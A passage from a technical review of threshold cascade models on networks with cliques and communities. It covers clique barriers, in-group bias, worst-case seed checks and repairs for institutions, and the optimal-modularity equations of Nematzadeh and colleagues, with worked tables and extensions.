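The range of mean degrees shifts for a different reason, because cliques change how often a cascade meets resistant nodes. In an ordinary random network, a link is more likely to lead to a node with many neighbours, and such nodes resist a single active neighbour. In a network made entirely of cliques, each node has exactly one link out of its clique, so a link between cliques is equally likely to lead to any node. If that node responds, it brings in the k − 1 other members of its clique, each with one link leading further. A global cascade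 is therefore possible if the average of (k − 1)F1 over all nodes is more than one. Without cliques, Watts's condition applies.

With θ = 0.15 and one of the degree distributions that Coupechoux and Lelarge use, these conditions allow global cascades at mean degrees between about 1.6 and 7.5 without cliques, and between about 2.0 and 8.5 with them. At some mean degrees, the effect changes direction as clustering increases. In a network with a mean degree of about 3.2, Coupechoux and Lelarge found that a little clustering raised the highest threshold at which one seed could start a global cascade, and more clustering lowered it again.

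All members of a clique have the same threshold in this model, which makes the barrier stronger than it might be in practice. Suppose that nine members of a clique of ten have θ = 0.15 and the tenth has θ = 0.1. If all outside neighbours are active, the tenth member activates. Each of the others then has two active neighbours out of ten, which is enough to activate them too.

### When people give more weight to their own group

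*Cascades on clique-based graphs* (Hackett and Gleeson, 2012) covers networks in which members of a clique can have any number of outside links. Hackett and Gleeson's main test used a million nodes with a mean degree of 3 and normally distributed thresholds. They compared a network without cliques to one in which most nodes belonged to a triangle or a clique of four. The network without cliques had the larger cascade at every mean threshold they plotted.

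They then gave each active neighbour in a node's own clique a weight of 1.3 and each one outside it a weight of 0.85. At mean thresholds of about 0.26 and above, the cascade was now larger in the network with cliques.

In-group bias of this kind makes it harder for a cascade to enter a group but easier for one to spread from within. With 20 neighbours and θ = 0.4, a node needs a total weight of eight to activate. Without the bias, any eight active neighbours are enough, whether inside or outside the group. With these weights, it takes ten outsiders but only seven insiders. Hackett and Gleeson's cascades could start from within because some nodes, including some in cliques, had thresholds below zero and activated on their own.

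However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of bias. In the network without cliques, every neighbour counts as an outsider, so the new weights reduce all influence there by 15 per cent, while many links in the other network gain weight. Part of the reversal may therefore come from a difference in total influence, and a fairer test would keep that total the same.

### Checking a network against every small set of seeds

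Morris's condition protects a particular group against any number of seeds outside it. *Institutional Harm through Threshold Cascades* gives a guarantee that covers every member of an institution and every possible set of up to k seeds. Members can differ in how much pressure activates them and in how strongly they influence each colleague. A member's resistance is the amount of pressure from active colleagues needed to activate it, in addition to the constant pressure from the institution's rules and incentives.

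The check adds up the k strongest influences on each member and compares the sum with that member's resistance. If every member's sum is below their resistance, no set of k seeds can activate anyone. If any member's sum reaches their resistance, the k colleagues with the most influence on that member can activate them as seeds. For example, suppose a member has a resistance of 1.5 and receives influences of 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Any two seeds exert at most 1.4, which is too little to activate the member, but the three strongest exert 1.6, which is enough.

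The check doesn't require simulating the cascade, because if the seeds activate nobody in the first step, everyone faces the same pressure in the second and nothing further happens. The check also works when some colleagues' misconduct deters others, for instance by triggering closer oversight. The most damaging set of seeds would leave those colleagues out, so they add nothing to the worst case.

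This guarantee is very strict because even one activation beyond the seeds counts as a cascade. If everyone has 20 equally influential neighbours and needs eight of them to be active, the check can rule out a cascade from at most seven seeds, even in a network of a million people. Eight seeds around one person would activate that person, although activation might spread no further.

The check also gives the same result whether the influences on a member come from inside or outside a group, as long as their strengths are the same. So although modular structure can limit how far a cascade spreads, it cannot improve this guarantee against the first activation.

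### Repairing a network that fails

An institution that fails the check can reduce the constant pressure on a member, which raises the member's resistance, or weaken the influence of particular colleagues. The repair method in *Institutional Harm through Threshold Cascades* searches for the combination of these changes that uses the fewest resources while keeping each member's worst-case pressure below their resistance by a chosen safety margin. Without the margin, there may be no such minimum, because whenever a repair brings pressure just below resistance, a slightly smaller repair could also work and use fewer resources.

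In an example with one seed, a member has a resistance of 0.7, the strongest influence on them is 0.9, and the margin is 0.1, so the gap to close is 0.3. If reducing constant pressure costs $2 per unit and weakening influence costs $5, the cheapest repair is to reduce constant pressure by 0.3, which costs $0.60. If larger changes never become cheaper per unit, the problem is convex, so standard software can find the best solution. The calculation can also treat each member separately, unless they share a budget.

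The minimal repair may leave an institution unable to function, because the optimisation does not require members to remain responsive to each other. The paper analyses this conflict between safety and function separately, assuming that useful and harmful influence flow through the same relationships. If two colleagues together must be able to exert a pressure of 0.8 on each member, two seeds can exert at least 0.8 on anyone. No design can then withstand every pair of seeds unless all members have a resistance above 0.8. If eight colleagues share the same total equally, two seeds exert 0.2. Spreading influence over more people makes an institution safer without reducing the total, as long as the number of seeds stays small.

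The guarantee and the repair depend on several assumptions:

- Active members stay active, and repeated exposure does not lower anyone's resistance.
- The constant pressure alone never activates anybody.
- Changes can be of any size. All-or-nothing choices, such as whether to reassign an employee, may make the cheapest repair much harder to find.
- Someone knows every member's resistance and the strength of every influence. The paper offers no way to estimate these from data, and calls this the main obstacle to practical use.

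### When a seed is already inside

The links that keep a cascade out of a group also help it spread once it has started inside. In a clique of ten with θ = 0.15, ten active outsiders have no effect, because each member has a link to only one of them. But two seeds inside the clique activate the other eight members at once. Each outside neighbour has only one link to the clique, so the cascade doesn't spread beyond the clique if those neighbours also need two active contacts.

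Whether groups can protect a network therefore depends on where the seeds are. Morris considers seeds scattered at random over an infinite network, rather than a single finite set. On a square grid, where everyone has four neighbours, a finite set of seeds cannot activate the whole grid if θ is above 1/4. Half of the grid, bounded by a straight line, can block the cascade because the people along its edge have three of their four neighbours inside. But scattered seeds are certain to fall inside any such half, and smaller groups have corners where people have at most two neighbours inside. Morris cites a result suggesting that the contagion threshold on the grid rises to 1/2 when seeds are scattered.

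In the network of nine-person regions it stays at 0.1. Any two adjacent regions are enough to form a small barrier, and if seeds are rare, most of these pairs contain none. Many small closed groups therefore protect better against scattered seeds than a few large ones, although the cascade may still spread through each group that contains seeds.

*Institutional Harm through Threshold Cascades* also describes a case in which separation is always harmful. It divides a large population into two groups, one more easily activated than the other. On its own, the first group would multiply a small amount of activity by 1.3 in each round, while the second would multiply it by 0.6. If people respond equally to both groups, the combined factor is 0.95 and the activity dies out. The activity grows if more than about 65 per cent of influence stays within each group. At 80 per cent, the factor is about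 1.09.

In this model, more separation between the groups always makes the inactive state less stable. This is consistent with Morris because the model assumes that some members of each group activate under almost no pressure, so neither group can keep a cascade out. Separation then only removes the moderating influence of the more resistant group on the other.

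## Why can an intermediate level of modularity give the largest cascade?

Links inside a community help a cascade spread there, but they also make it harder for a cascade to enter from another community. If the total number of links is fixed, each added bridge between two communities means one fewer link inside them. A cascade may never build up in the community where it starts if there are too many bridges, and it may never leave that community if there are too few.

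### Earlier models

In *Cascading Dynamics in Modular Networks*, Galstyan and Cohen (2008) studied a group of 5,000 nodes loosely linked to a group of 15,000. Nodes had an average of 15 neighbours in their own group, and each node in the smaller group had about four in the larger one. A tenth of the smaller group were seeds. When a node needed two active neighbours to activate, the cascade spread quickly through both groups. When it needed four, activation levelled off for a while before spreading through the rest of the network, because the two groups activated at different times. Galstyan and Cohen also derived the minimum number of links between the groups that lets a cascade spread from one to the other.

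In their model, a cascade needs a minimum number of bridges to spread between groups, but adding more never holds it back. This is because a node activates once a fixed number of its neighbours are active, and adding bridges removes no links within the groups.

Gleeson (2008), in *Cascades on correlated and modular random networks*, supplied the equations that most later work uses, which cover any number of communities, each with its own degree distribution. Snyder, Cai and D'Souza (2020), in *Degree-targeted cascades in modular, degree-heterogeneous networks*, repeated his test on four communities joined in a ring, with 4 per cent of links between communities and θ = 0.18. Seeds made up 1 per cent of one community. The cascade reached the four communities at different times and eventually spread through all of them, and the equations matched simulations on 500,000 nodes almost exactly.

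Two groups then found the upper limit independently. Nematzadeh and colleagues used the model that the rest of this section follows. Melnik, Porter and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamics on Modular Networks with Heterogeneous Correlations*, used 25,000 nodes in communities of unequal size, with a mean degree of 10 and θ = 0.18, and seeded 5 per cent of the largest community. As they raised μ, the cascade first stayed in that community, then spread through the network, and finally failed even in the seeded community.

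### Two communities and a fixed number of links

Nematzadeh and colleagues divide the nodes at random into two equal communities, A and B. They place a fraction μ of the links between random pairs of nodes in different communities, and the rest between random pairs in the same community. Changing μ moves links without changing their number, so the mean degree z stays the same. All seeds are in A, so if they are a fraction ρ0 of all nodes, they are a fraction 2ρ0 of the nodes in A.

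The equations follow two quantities, y_A and y_B. Each is the probability that a node in that community is active, as seen by a neighbour that is still inactive. From these come x_A and x_B, the probabilities that a randomly chosen neighbour of a node in A or in B is active:

x_A = (1 − μ)y_A + μy_B

x_B = (1 − μ)y_B + μy_A.

A node in A has a share 1 − μ of its neighbours in A and a share μ in B, and the reverse holds for a node in B. At each step the new values are

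y_A = 2ρ0 + (1 − 2ρ0)T(x_A)

y_B = T(x_B).

The first term for A is the share of seeds. The second is the share of other nodes multiplied by T(x_A), the probability that such a node has enough active neighbours. B has no seeds, so only the second term remains. The function T is

T(x) = Σ_k (k p_k / z) Σ_m binom(k − 1, m) x^m (1 − x)^(k − 1 − m),

where p_k is the share of nodes with k neighbours, binom(k − 1, m) is the number of ways to choose m neighbours out of k − 1, and m runs from θk, rounded up, to k − 1. Its parts have these meanings:

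- The factor k p_k / z is the probability that a link leads to a node with k neighbours. It contains k because a node with twice as many links is twice as likely to be at the end of one.
- The inner sum is the probability that at least θk of the node's neighbours are active. It uses k − 1 neighbours because the remaining one is the inactive node from which we are looking.
- The powers of x and 1 − x treat the neighbours as independent, which requires a locally tree-like network.

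The calculation starts from y_A = 2ρ0 and y_B = 0 and repeats until nothing changes. The final active share of each community then comes from a similar sum over all k neighbours, with p_k in place of k p_k / z. (Nematzadeh and colleagues print y_A in this last sum where x_A belongs, as the corresponding equation of Snyder and colleagues shows.)

A simpler version, the mean-field approximation, treats the active share of a community and the active share among an inactive node's neighbours as the same. It puts the final active shares directly into the sum over all k neighbours.

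### Following a cascade at three values of μ

In the main example of Nematzadeh and colleagues, z = 20, θ = 0.4 and ρ0 = 0.17, so seeds make up 34 per cent of A. A node with 20 neighbours activates when at least eight of them are active. At the start, a node in A has on average 20 × 0.34 × (1 − μ) seeds among its neighbours, which is 6.1 at μ = 0.10, 5.1 at μ = 0.25 and 4.1 at μ = 0.40. These averages are all below eight, but the number varies between nodes, and some have enough seed neighbours to activate.

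Repeating the equations gives these values of y_A and y_B, in per cent:

| Step | A, μ = 0.10 | B, μ = 0.10 | A, μ = 0.25 | B, μ = 0.25 | A, μ = 0.40 | B, μ = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34 | 0 | 34 | 0 | 34 | 0 |
| 1 | 44 | 0 | 38 | 0 | 35 | 0 |
| 2 | 62 | 0 | 41 | 0 | 35 | 0 |
| 3 | 93 | 0 | 44 | 0 | 35 | 0 |
| 5 | 100 | 0 | 54 | 0 | 36 | 0 |
| 8 | 100 | 0 | 97 | 2 | 36 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 12 | 36 | 0 |
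| 14 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 36 | 0 |

At μ = 0.10, every node in A is active within five steps. But a node in B has only two neighbours in A on average, and fewer than one in a thousand nodes in B ever activate.

At μ = 0.25, A takes longer to activate because a quarter of its nodes' neighbours are in B and inactive. The first step adds only about 4 percentage points, and the next two add about 3 each. The increases then get larger, and after eight steps nearly all of A is active. A node in B then has five active neighbours on average. A few have eight or more and activate, which gives others eight active neighbours too.

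At μ = 0.40, a fully active A would give the average node in B eight active neighbours, more than enough to start a cascade there. But fewer than 2 per cent of A's inactive nodes activate in the first step, and each later step activates fewer. The cascade stops with 36 per cent of A active, including the 34 per cent that were seeds, and less than 1 per cent of B active.

Under the fraction rule, a bridge from A hinders activation in A in two ways. It replaces a neighbour who might have been a seed, and the new neighbour counts among the k of which a fraction θ must be active. If bridges were added without removing internal links, the inactive neighbours in B would still lower the active fraction. When nodes respond to fractions, there can therefore be an upper limit on μ even if the number of links is not fixed.

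### How many seeds does a global cascade need?

Nematzadeh and colleagues plot the outcome for every combination of μ and ρ0, and find three regions: no spread, local spread that fills only A, and global spread. Solving the equations at the three seed fractions they discuss gives these limits:

| ρ0 | A fills if | B follows if | Global cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Never | – | Never |
| 0.13 | μ is below 0.155 | μ is above 0.208 | Never |
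| 0.17 | μ is below 0.30 | μ is above 0.208 | μ between 0.208 and 0.30 |

At ρ0 = 0.13, any network with enough internal links for the cascade to fill A has too few bridges for it to spread through B. With more seeds, A can fill with fewer internal links, and at ρ0 = 0.142 a network can have just enough internal links and just enough bridges. This is the smallest seed fraction that gives a global cascade, and it does so only at μ = 0.208. Larger seed fractions also give global cascades at higher values of μ.

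Without communities, at μ = 1/2, a global cascade needs a seed fraction of ρ0 = 0.208, so the best modular network needs about a third fewer seeds. Above about ρ0 = 0.208, no value of μ up to 1/2 is too high for a global cascade, which requires only enough bridges.

The value 0.208 appears twice, as a share of links and as a share of seeds, because both problems lead to the same equation. When A is fully active, y_A = 1, and the equations for B combine into

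x_B = μ + (1 − μ)T(x_B).

A single random network in which a share μ of the nodes are seeds obeys exactly this equation, so a fully active A affects B as if a share μ of B's own nodes were seeds. With z = 20 and θ = 0.4, a single random network needs at least 20.8 per cent of its nodes as seeds for a cascade to spread, so B needs μ to be at least 0.208. Without bridges, A also needs 20.8 per cent of its own nodes as seeds, which is 10.4 per cent of the whole network. This is why nothing spreads at ρ0 = 0.10, whatever the value of μ.

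The change at the lower limit is abrupt. At μ = 0.20, with A fully active, activation stops spreading in B when between 4 and 5 per cent of its nodes are active. At μ = 0.21, all of B activates.

These results require seeds that make up a sizeable share of the population. In *Impact of Community Structure on Cascades* (2016), Moharrami, Subramanian and colleagues studied threshold cascades on sparse random networks with communities. When there were only a few seeds, communities had little effect on the final number of adopters, and the highest threshold that allowed a cascade was the same as in a single community. Communities had a large effect once the seeds were a fraction of the population.

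### Why only the upper limit depends on the seeds

The upper limit depends on whether the cascade can fill A, which depends on how many seeds A's nodes have as neighbours. Raising ρ0 from 0.13 to 0.17 moves this limit from 0.155 to 0.30. The lower limit depends on what happens in B after A has filled, when it no longer matters which nodes in A were active first.

Snyder and colleagues proved this second point. The rule never deactivates a node, and an extra active node never prevents another from activating. So if some set of seeds in A activates the whole network, starting with all of A active must do so too. They also show that A stays ahead of B throughout, provided that μ is below 1/2 and the two communities have the same degree distribution. B therefore cannot fill unless A does. Once a cascade has filled A, B will fill only if it would have done so with all of A active from the start,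 which depends only on μ and the degree distribution.

Filling A took fewer seeds when they were chosen for having the most neighbours than when they were chosen at random, but both kinds of seed needed the same minimum μ to fill B. When the two communities had different degree distributions, this minimum depended mainly on B, the community without seeds. It was about 0.23 when degrees varied widely in B but not in A, and about 0.19 in the reverse case.

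The proof concerns full activation in an infinite network. The minimum it gives holds for any choice of seeds in A, but reaching it doesn't guarantee a global cascade, because the seeds must also be able to activate all of A.

### Which inequality gives 0.2175?

Nematzadeh and colleagues report that a global cascade needs the fewest seeds at μ ≈ 0.2175, while the calculation above gives 0.208. The difference comes from nodes with exactly a fraction θ of their neighbors active. These nodes stay inactive under the stated update rule but activate in the printed equations.

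With θ = 0.4, a node can be exactly at the threshold only if its number of neighbours is a multiple of five, which is true of about one node in five. That is enough to move the limits:

| | At least θ | More than θ |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit on μ | 0.208 | 0.217 |
| Upper limit on μ at ρ0 = 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Smallest seed fraction for a global cascade | 0.142 | 0.151 |

The published value matches the strict rule, so Nematzadeh and colleagues probably calculated it with that rule rather than with their printed equations. Both rules give an optimal range, but 0.2175 should not be used with the "at least θ" convention.

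### Why simple contagion has no such optimum

In a simple contagion, moving links from inside a community to bridges does not weaken the start of a cascade. Suppose each link transmits with probability 0.06 in the same two-community network. A node reached through a link has 20 other neighbours on average, because the degrees follow a Poisson distribution. It therefore activates an average of 20 × 0.06 = 1.2 of them for any value of μ, and a larger μ only means that more of these nodes are in the other community.

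If a cascade takes off in a very large network, it reaches about 31 per cent of each community for any μ above zero. Communities affect how soon this happens. At μ = 0.01, only 9 per cent of the new activations in the tenth step are in B, on average, compared with 45 per cent at μ = 0.10. With no bridges, the cascade stays in A. Nematzadeh, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal modularity in complex contagion*, likewise describe communities as only slowing a simple contagion.

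Simple contagion differs from the threshold model in the effect of repeated exposures. In a simple contagion, several exposures have less effect if they all reach the same person in community A than if they are spread over people in both communities. In a complex contagion, concentrating exposures in A first helps the contagion spread. Aiyappa, Flammini and Ahn (2023) argue in *Emergence of simple and complex contagion dynamics from weighted belief networks* that optimal modularity occurs only with complex contagion.

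In the earlier example where separation helped activity survive, one group was more easily activated than the other. Here, A and B have the same thresholds and degree distribution, so the optimum comes only from reinforcement.

Melnik, Porter and colleagues compare the two kinds of contagion on networks with many communities. For bond percolation at μ = 0.2, a calculation that ignored the communities predicted the size of the largest connected group extremely well. For the threshold model with seeds in one community, the same kind of calculation predicted almost no spread beyond the seeds at any μ. It failed to predict the global cascades at intermediate values of μ because it treated the seeds as if they were scattered over the whole network.

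### How well the equations match simulations

Nematzadeh and colleagues averaged 1,000 simulations, each with a new network and new seeds. The tree-based equations closely matched the simulations. The mean-field approximation also produced an optimal range of modularity, but it predicted global cascades in cases where the simulations produced none.

The mean-field approximation is inaccurate because a node that activates makes its neighbours more likely to be active, and the approximation then counts those neighbours among the ones that could have activated the node. The tree-based equations avoid this error by leaving out one neighbour. With the "at least θ" rule, the mean-field approximation gives a lower limit on μ of about 0.19 instead of 0.208.

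Snyder and colleagues found that even the tree-based equations slightly but consistently overestimated how many bridges a cascade needed to cross to the second community in their networks of 25,000 nodes. They suggest that short loops in finite networks let a seed reach the same node by several paths, exposing that node repeatedly. Loops may not be the whole explanation, because a network of this size with a mean degree of 20 and no exceptionally well-connected nodes has a clustering coefficient of only about 0.001.

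The equations reproduced the pattern in the simulations of Melnik, Porter and colleagues but placed the two transitions less accurately. Their method of building networks gives each node nearly the same share of outside links, whereas in the equations this share varies by chance. When they rebuilt the networks at random, keeping only the overall pattern of links, the equations matched the simulations very well.

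## How far does the optimal-modularity result hold?

The example in the previous section assumed two equal communities, with all seeds in one of them. It also assumed that nodes never deactivate and that each new bridge replaces a link inside a community. The optimum depends on only some of these assumptions. The assumption about bridges matters most for stopping a cascade, because cutting a bridge can have a different effect from replacing it with a link inside a community. Unless stated otherwise, the calculations below use the same mean degree (z = 20) and threshold (θ = 0.4) as before.

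### More than two communities

In their 2018 chapter, Nematzadeh and colleagues placed all seeds in one of several equal communities and again found that global cascades needed an intermediate μ. With more communities, global cascades also needed a lower threshold, because the seeded community's bridges were spread across several other communities instead of all leading to one.

The equations for two communities show how strong this dilution is. Suppose there are d communities, all equally linked to each other, and the seeded one is fully active. A node elsewhere has a share μ/(d − 1) of its neighbours in the seeded community, and this share must reach 0.208 before the cascade can spread. With two communities, μ must be at least 0.208. With three it must be at least 0.416, and with six it would have to exceed 1, so at this threshold one active community cannot activate five others, however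 many bridges there are. The dilution is weaker if each community has links to only a few others, as in Gleeson's ring of four.

Nematzadeh and colleagues also used a standard method for generating networks in which both degrees and community sizes vary widely. They still found an optimal modularity with 25,000 nodes, a mean degree of 10 and θ = 0.3.

### Seeds in every community

The chapter's next test had 160 communities of 160 nodes each, with seeds placed at random across the whole network. An intermediate μ again gave the largest cascades. But when every community had exactly the same number of seeds, μ had no effect on the final cascade size.

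This follows from symmetry. If every community starts with the same share of seeds, all of them have the same active share y at every step. The active share of a node's neighbours is then (1 − μ)y + μy = y, whatever the value of μ. Moharrami and colleagues proved that such communities behave exactly like a single community with the same total mean degree if the numbers of links follow the same Poisson distributions in each community.

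Random placement gives a different result because small communities receive unequal shares of seeds by chance. If 19 per cent of nodes are seeds, the share in a community of 160 has a standard deviation of 3.1 percentage points. A very large community without bridges fills once 20.8 per cent of its nodes are seeds. If that threshold also applied to communities of 160, more than a quarter of them would have enough seeds to fill. In communities of 65,528 nodes, the size used in the original two-community simulations, the standard deviation is only 0.15 points, so practically none would. Randomly placed seeds can therefore produce an optimum only if communities are small.

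Nodes in a community tend to activate almost together, so Nematzadeh and colleagues treat each community as one large node, whose threshold depends on how many seeds it contains. For example, if all other communities are active, a community in which a share s of the nodes are seeds activates once s + μ − sμ reaches 0.208. At μ = 0.10 it needs 12 per cent of its nodes as seeds, and at μ = 0.208 it needs none. Communities with many seeds activate first, which makes it easier for those with fewer seeds to activate.

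The sociologist Mark Granovetter found a similar pattern among individuals in his 1978 threshold model of crowds. If their thresholds are too similar, nobody goes first, and if they are too different, the first few cannot persuade the rest. Nematzadeh and colleagues tested this for communities by keeping the average seed share at 19 per cent and varying how unequally the seeds were distributed among them. Cascades were largest at intermediate inequality and intermediate μ.

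Simple cases with many large communities show why both extremes fail:

| Where the seeds are | Standard deviation of seed shares | Global cascade |
|---|---|---|
| 19% of every community | 0 | At no μ |
| 38% of half the communities | 0.19 | At μ = 0.5, for example |
| All of 19% of the communities | 0.39 | At no μ |

If every community has an equal share of the seeds, the network behaves like a single community with 19 per cent seeds, which is less than the 20.8 per cent needed for a global cascade. If only half of the communities have seeds, half of all bridges join a seeded community to an unseeded one, and the network behaves like the two-community model with a mixing parameter of μ/2. At μ = 0.5 this is 0.25, which is inside the range that allows a global cascade. If the seeds completely fill a few communities, many of their links lead to other seeds and don't help the cascade spread.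 In any other community, on average at most 19 per cent of a node's neighbours are seeds, which is again too few.

The best placement also depends on how dense each community is. Moharrami and colleagues calculated cascades in two communities with θ = 0.25 and 5 per cent of nodes as seeds. Nodes had on average 7 internal links in one community and 12 in the other, and one bridge each. Seeds spread over both communities started no cascade, but the same number placed only in the sparser community started one that spread through it and then through the denser one. In other cases, only spreading the seeds worked. With 17 and 12 internal links, and with the best-connected nodes as seeds, the only successful placement they tried put a quarter of the seeds in the denser community and the rest in the sparser one.

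Community size also matters. In *Maximizing Influence Propagation in Networks with Community Structure* (2009), a global cascade generally needed far fewer seeds in total when they were placed in the smaller community. This held whether nodes needed a fixed number or a fixed fraction of their neighbours to be active.

### Seeds with many neighbours

The choice of seeds in community A affects only the upper limit on μ, because well-connected seeds fill A more easily. Snyder and colleagues showed this on the ring of four communities, after raising the threshold from 0.18 to 0.21. The cascade barely spread when they seeded a random 1 per cent of the first community, but it became global when they seeded the 1 per cent with the most neighbours. These best-connected nodes hold about 2.3 per cent of the link ends in their community, so a node's neighbour there is more than twice as likely to be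 a seed as it is under random seeding.

The difference increases when degrees are more unequal. Snyder and colleagues mixed a Poisson degree distribution with one that has a few extremely well-connected nodes. As they increased the share of the latter, random seeds more often failed to fill their own community, while it took fewer of the best-connected nodes to start a global cascade. The minimum μ for reaching the second community stayed between 0.20 and 0.26 for both kinds of seed.

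Keeping μ below that minimum therefore protects the second community even from carefully chosen seeds in the first, but not if some of the seeds are in the second.

### Speed

Cascades can take very different times to reach the whole network. In *Network Modularity Controls the Speed of Information Diffusion*, Peng, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2020) simulated two communities with 100,000 nodes in total, z = 10, θ = 0.35 and ρ0 = 0.1. At each step they updated a random 1 per cent of the nodes. They defined speed as the increase in the active share divided by the number of steps until the cascade stopped. Global cascades occurred for μ between about 0.13 and 0.24 and were fastest at μ = 0.17.

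At μ = 0.13, the seeded community filled quickly, but by then the cascade had barely started in the other one. At μ = 0.21, the two communities finished almost together, but later than at μ = 0.17, because the seeded community had fewer internal links and took longer to fill. Nematzadeh and colleagues found the same slowdown at both edges of the range in their example with z = 20.

The cascade slows down near each limit because it has to pass a point where it almost stops. At that point, each round adds only a small share g of the nodes, and when the active share is a distance u from it, a round adds about g + au², where a is a constant. The number of rounds needed to get past is about the integral of 1/(g + au²) over u, which is π/√(ag). Close to the limit, g is proportional to the distance between μ and the limit, so cutting that distance to a quarter doubles the delay.

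The best μ for speed depends on the number of seeds. Peng and colleagues found that with ρ0 = 0.2 instead of 0.1, the cascade was fastest at μ = 0.5, where the network has no communities. There were enough seeds to fill the first community at any μ, so more bridges only helped the cascade reach the second.

The optimal modularity also depends on how large the cascade has to become and how long it has to spread. With ρ0 = 0.1, a cascade reached 15 per cent of the network soonest at μ = 0, when all links were internal, and 99 per cent soonest at μ = 0.17. After 500 steps, when each node had updated five times on average, the largest cascade was at μ = 0, and after 1,500 steps it was at μ = 0.17. Strong communities can therefore leave less time to stop a cascade where it starts, even if they prevent it from spreading further.

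Peng and colleagues also rewired seven real networks, including part of Twitter and a network of scientific co-authors, to raise or lower their modularity, and placed the seeds at random. In these networks too, cascades spread fastest at a particular modularity, which varied with the network and the seed fraction. However, replacing links within communities with bridges between communities also breaks up triangles, so clustering would have fallen along with modularity. This may account for part of the effect.

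### Communities of different density

The two communities in the original model have the same mean degree. Curato and Lillo (2016), in *Optimal information diffusion in stochastic block models*, dropped this condition while keeping the total number of links fixed. They varied the density of links inside each of two equal groups and between them, using 1,000 nodes and the same z, θ and seed fraction as in the main example. Global cascades occurred in three kinds of network:

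- two communities with more links inside than between them
- a dense core that contained the seeds, with a sparse periphery
- two groups with nearly all links running between them

The third result means that raising μ beyond 1/2 can make global cascades possible again. If all links run between the groups, a node in the unseeded group has neighbours only in the seeded group, where 34 per cent of nodes are seeds. Without group structure, only 17 per cent of the node's neighbours would be seeds.

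Curato and Lillo then looked for the network in which a global cascade needed the fewest seeds. The best networks needed seeds in 26 per cent of the first group, or 13 per cent of all nodes, compared with about 15 per cent of all nodes for two communities of equal density under the same "more than θ" rule. In the best networks, nodes in the seeded group averaged 30 to 36 neighbours and nodes in the other group averaged 4 to 10. Nodes in both groups had only two neighbours in the opposite group on average. Two such bridges are a small share of the links of a node with 30 neighbours, but 20 to 50 per cent of the links of a node in the sparse group. Unequal density therefore makes the trade-off behind optimal modularity less severe.

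Seeds in the periphery could activate the core at θ = 0.2 but not at θ = 0.4. Nie, Shu and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Core-periphery structure induces double phase transitions in information cascades*, using a single seed, 100,000 nodes, a mean degree of 10 and θ = 0.18. In one example, the core contained 5 per cent of the nodes, and a fifth of all links ran between the core and the periphery. They varied α, the share of the remaining links that lay inside the core.

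A cascade could spread through both parts only if α was between about 0.51 and 0.76. Below that range, nodes in the periphery have too many neighbours for one active neighbour to activate them, and above it the core is too dense to activate. At α = 0.76, a core node has about 142 neighbours on average and needs about 26 active ones, but only 20 of its neighbours are in the periphery. The cascade spreads through the periphery first, so it has to enter the core through nodes with unusually many links to the periphery. For α between 0.76 and 0.85, the cascade stayed almost entirely in the periphery, and above 0.85 it died out.

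Here the arrangement of links determines whether one seed can start a global cascade, whereas it made no difference in the symmetric communities studied by Moharrami and colleagues. It matters here because moving links into the core also lowers the mean degree of the periphery, and cascades from one seed depend strongly on mean degree. The range of α is therefore not evidence that modularity alone has an optimum for single seeds.

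### Reversible adoption

People can give up a behaviour after adopting it. Su, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal community structure for social contagions*, modelled this on a network of two communities with a million nodes in total and a mean degree of 20. Each active node passed a unit of information to each inactive neighbour with probability λ, and a node activated once it had received five units. Active nodes became inactive with probability 0.1 per step and could later reactivate.

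With a seed fraction of 0.07 and λ at 0.7 or 0.9, the behaviour persisted in both communities only at intermediate values of μ. With a seed fraction of 0.4, adding bridges never stopped the behaviour. For some values of λ, the same network ended up active if it started with many seeds and inactive if it started with few.

Su and colleagues add, without giving figures, that their conclusions also hold when the seeds are chosen at random from both communities. This is hard to reconcile with the symmetry argument above. In communities this large, random placement gives each community almost the same share of seeds, and μ then has no effect in the paper's equations on the average amount of information a node receives.

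The optimum also extends beyond models with a fixed threshold. Aiyappa and colleagues found the same outcomes (no spread, local spread and global spread) in a model where a new set of beliefs competes with an established one.

### Replacing bridges and cutting them

In the model of Su and colleagues, nodes respond to the amount of information they receive, not to the fraction of their neighbours that are active. Too many bridges could still stop the cascade, because each bridge replaced an internal link. Galstyan and Cohen's model, which also used a fixed number but treated bridges as extra links, had no such upper limit. The effect of more bridges therefore depends both on the activation rule and on what happens to the other links:

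| A node activates when | Bridges replace internal links | Bridges are extra links |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of neighbours are active | More bridges can stop a cascade | More bridges never stop a cascade |
| A fixed fraction of neighbours are active | More bridges can stop a cascade | More bridges can stop a cascade |

The entry "never" has a short proof. Suppose each node activates once a certain number of its neighbours are active, where the number may differ between nodes but does not change when links are deleted. Take a network and a copy of it with some links missing, and start both with the same seeds. At the start, every active node in the copy is also active in the original. If this is true at one step, it is true at the next, because a node that activates in the copy has those same active neighbours in the original, and they are enough to activate it there. By induction,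 every node the cascade reaches in the copy is also reached in the original. Deleting links therefore can never enlarge a cascade, and adding them can never shrink one.

Each deletion also gives limited protection. *Influence Maximization Under Generic Threshold-based Non-submodular Model* (2020) shows that cutting the connection between two nodes raises the smallest number of seeds that can activate the whole network by at most one. A set of seeds that activates the original network still works after the cut if we add whichever of the two nodes originally activated later. The earlier one did not need the connection, because the other was still inactive at the time. Raising the minimum from 10 seeds to 60 therefore requires at least 50 cuts.

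The proof fails for the fraction rule because deleting a link also changes how many active neighbours a node needs. Suppose θ = 0.45 and two of a node's five neighbours are active. The active fraction is 0.40, so the node stays inactive. If it loses its link to an inactive neighbour, the fraction rises to two out of four, or 0.50, and the node activates.

The same can happen across a whole network. In simulations with θ = 0.2 on random networks of 100,000 nodes, *Threshold cascade dynamics on signed random networks* (2022) found almost no global cascades when the mean degree was above about 4.3. Deleting a fifth of the links at random from a network with a mean degree of 5 lowers the mean degree to 4, where global cascades are possible.

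Cutting bridges can have this effect too. In the main two-community example, with ρ0 = 0.17, cutting all bridges before the cascade starts changes its final size as follows:

| μ | Active share with bridges | Active share after cutting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.40 | 18% | 50% |

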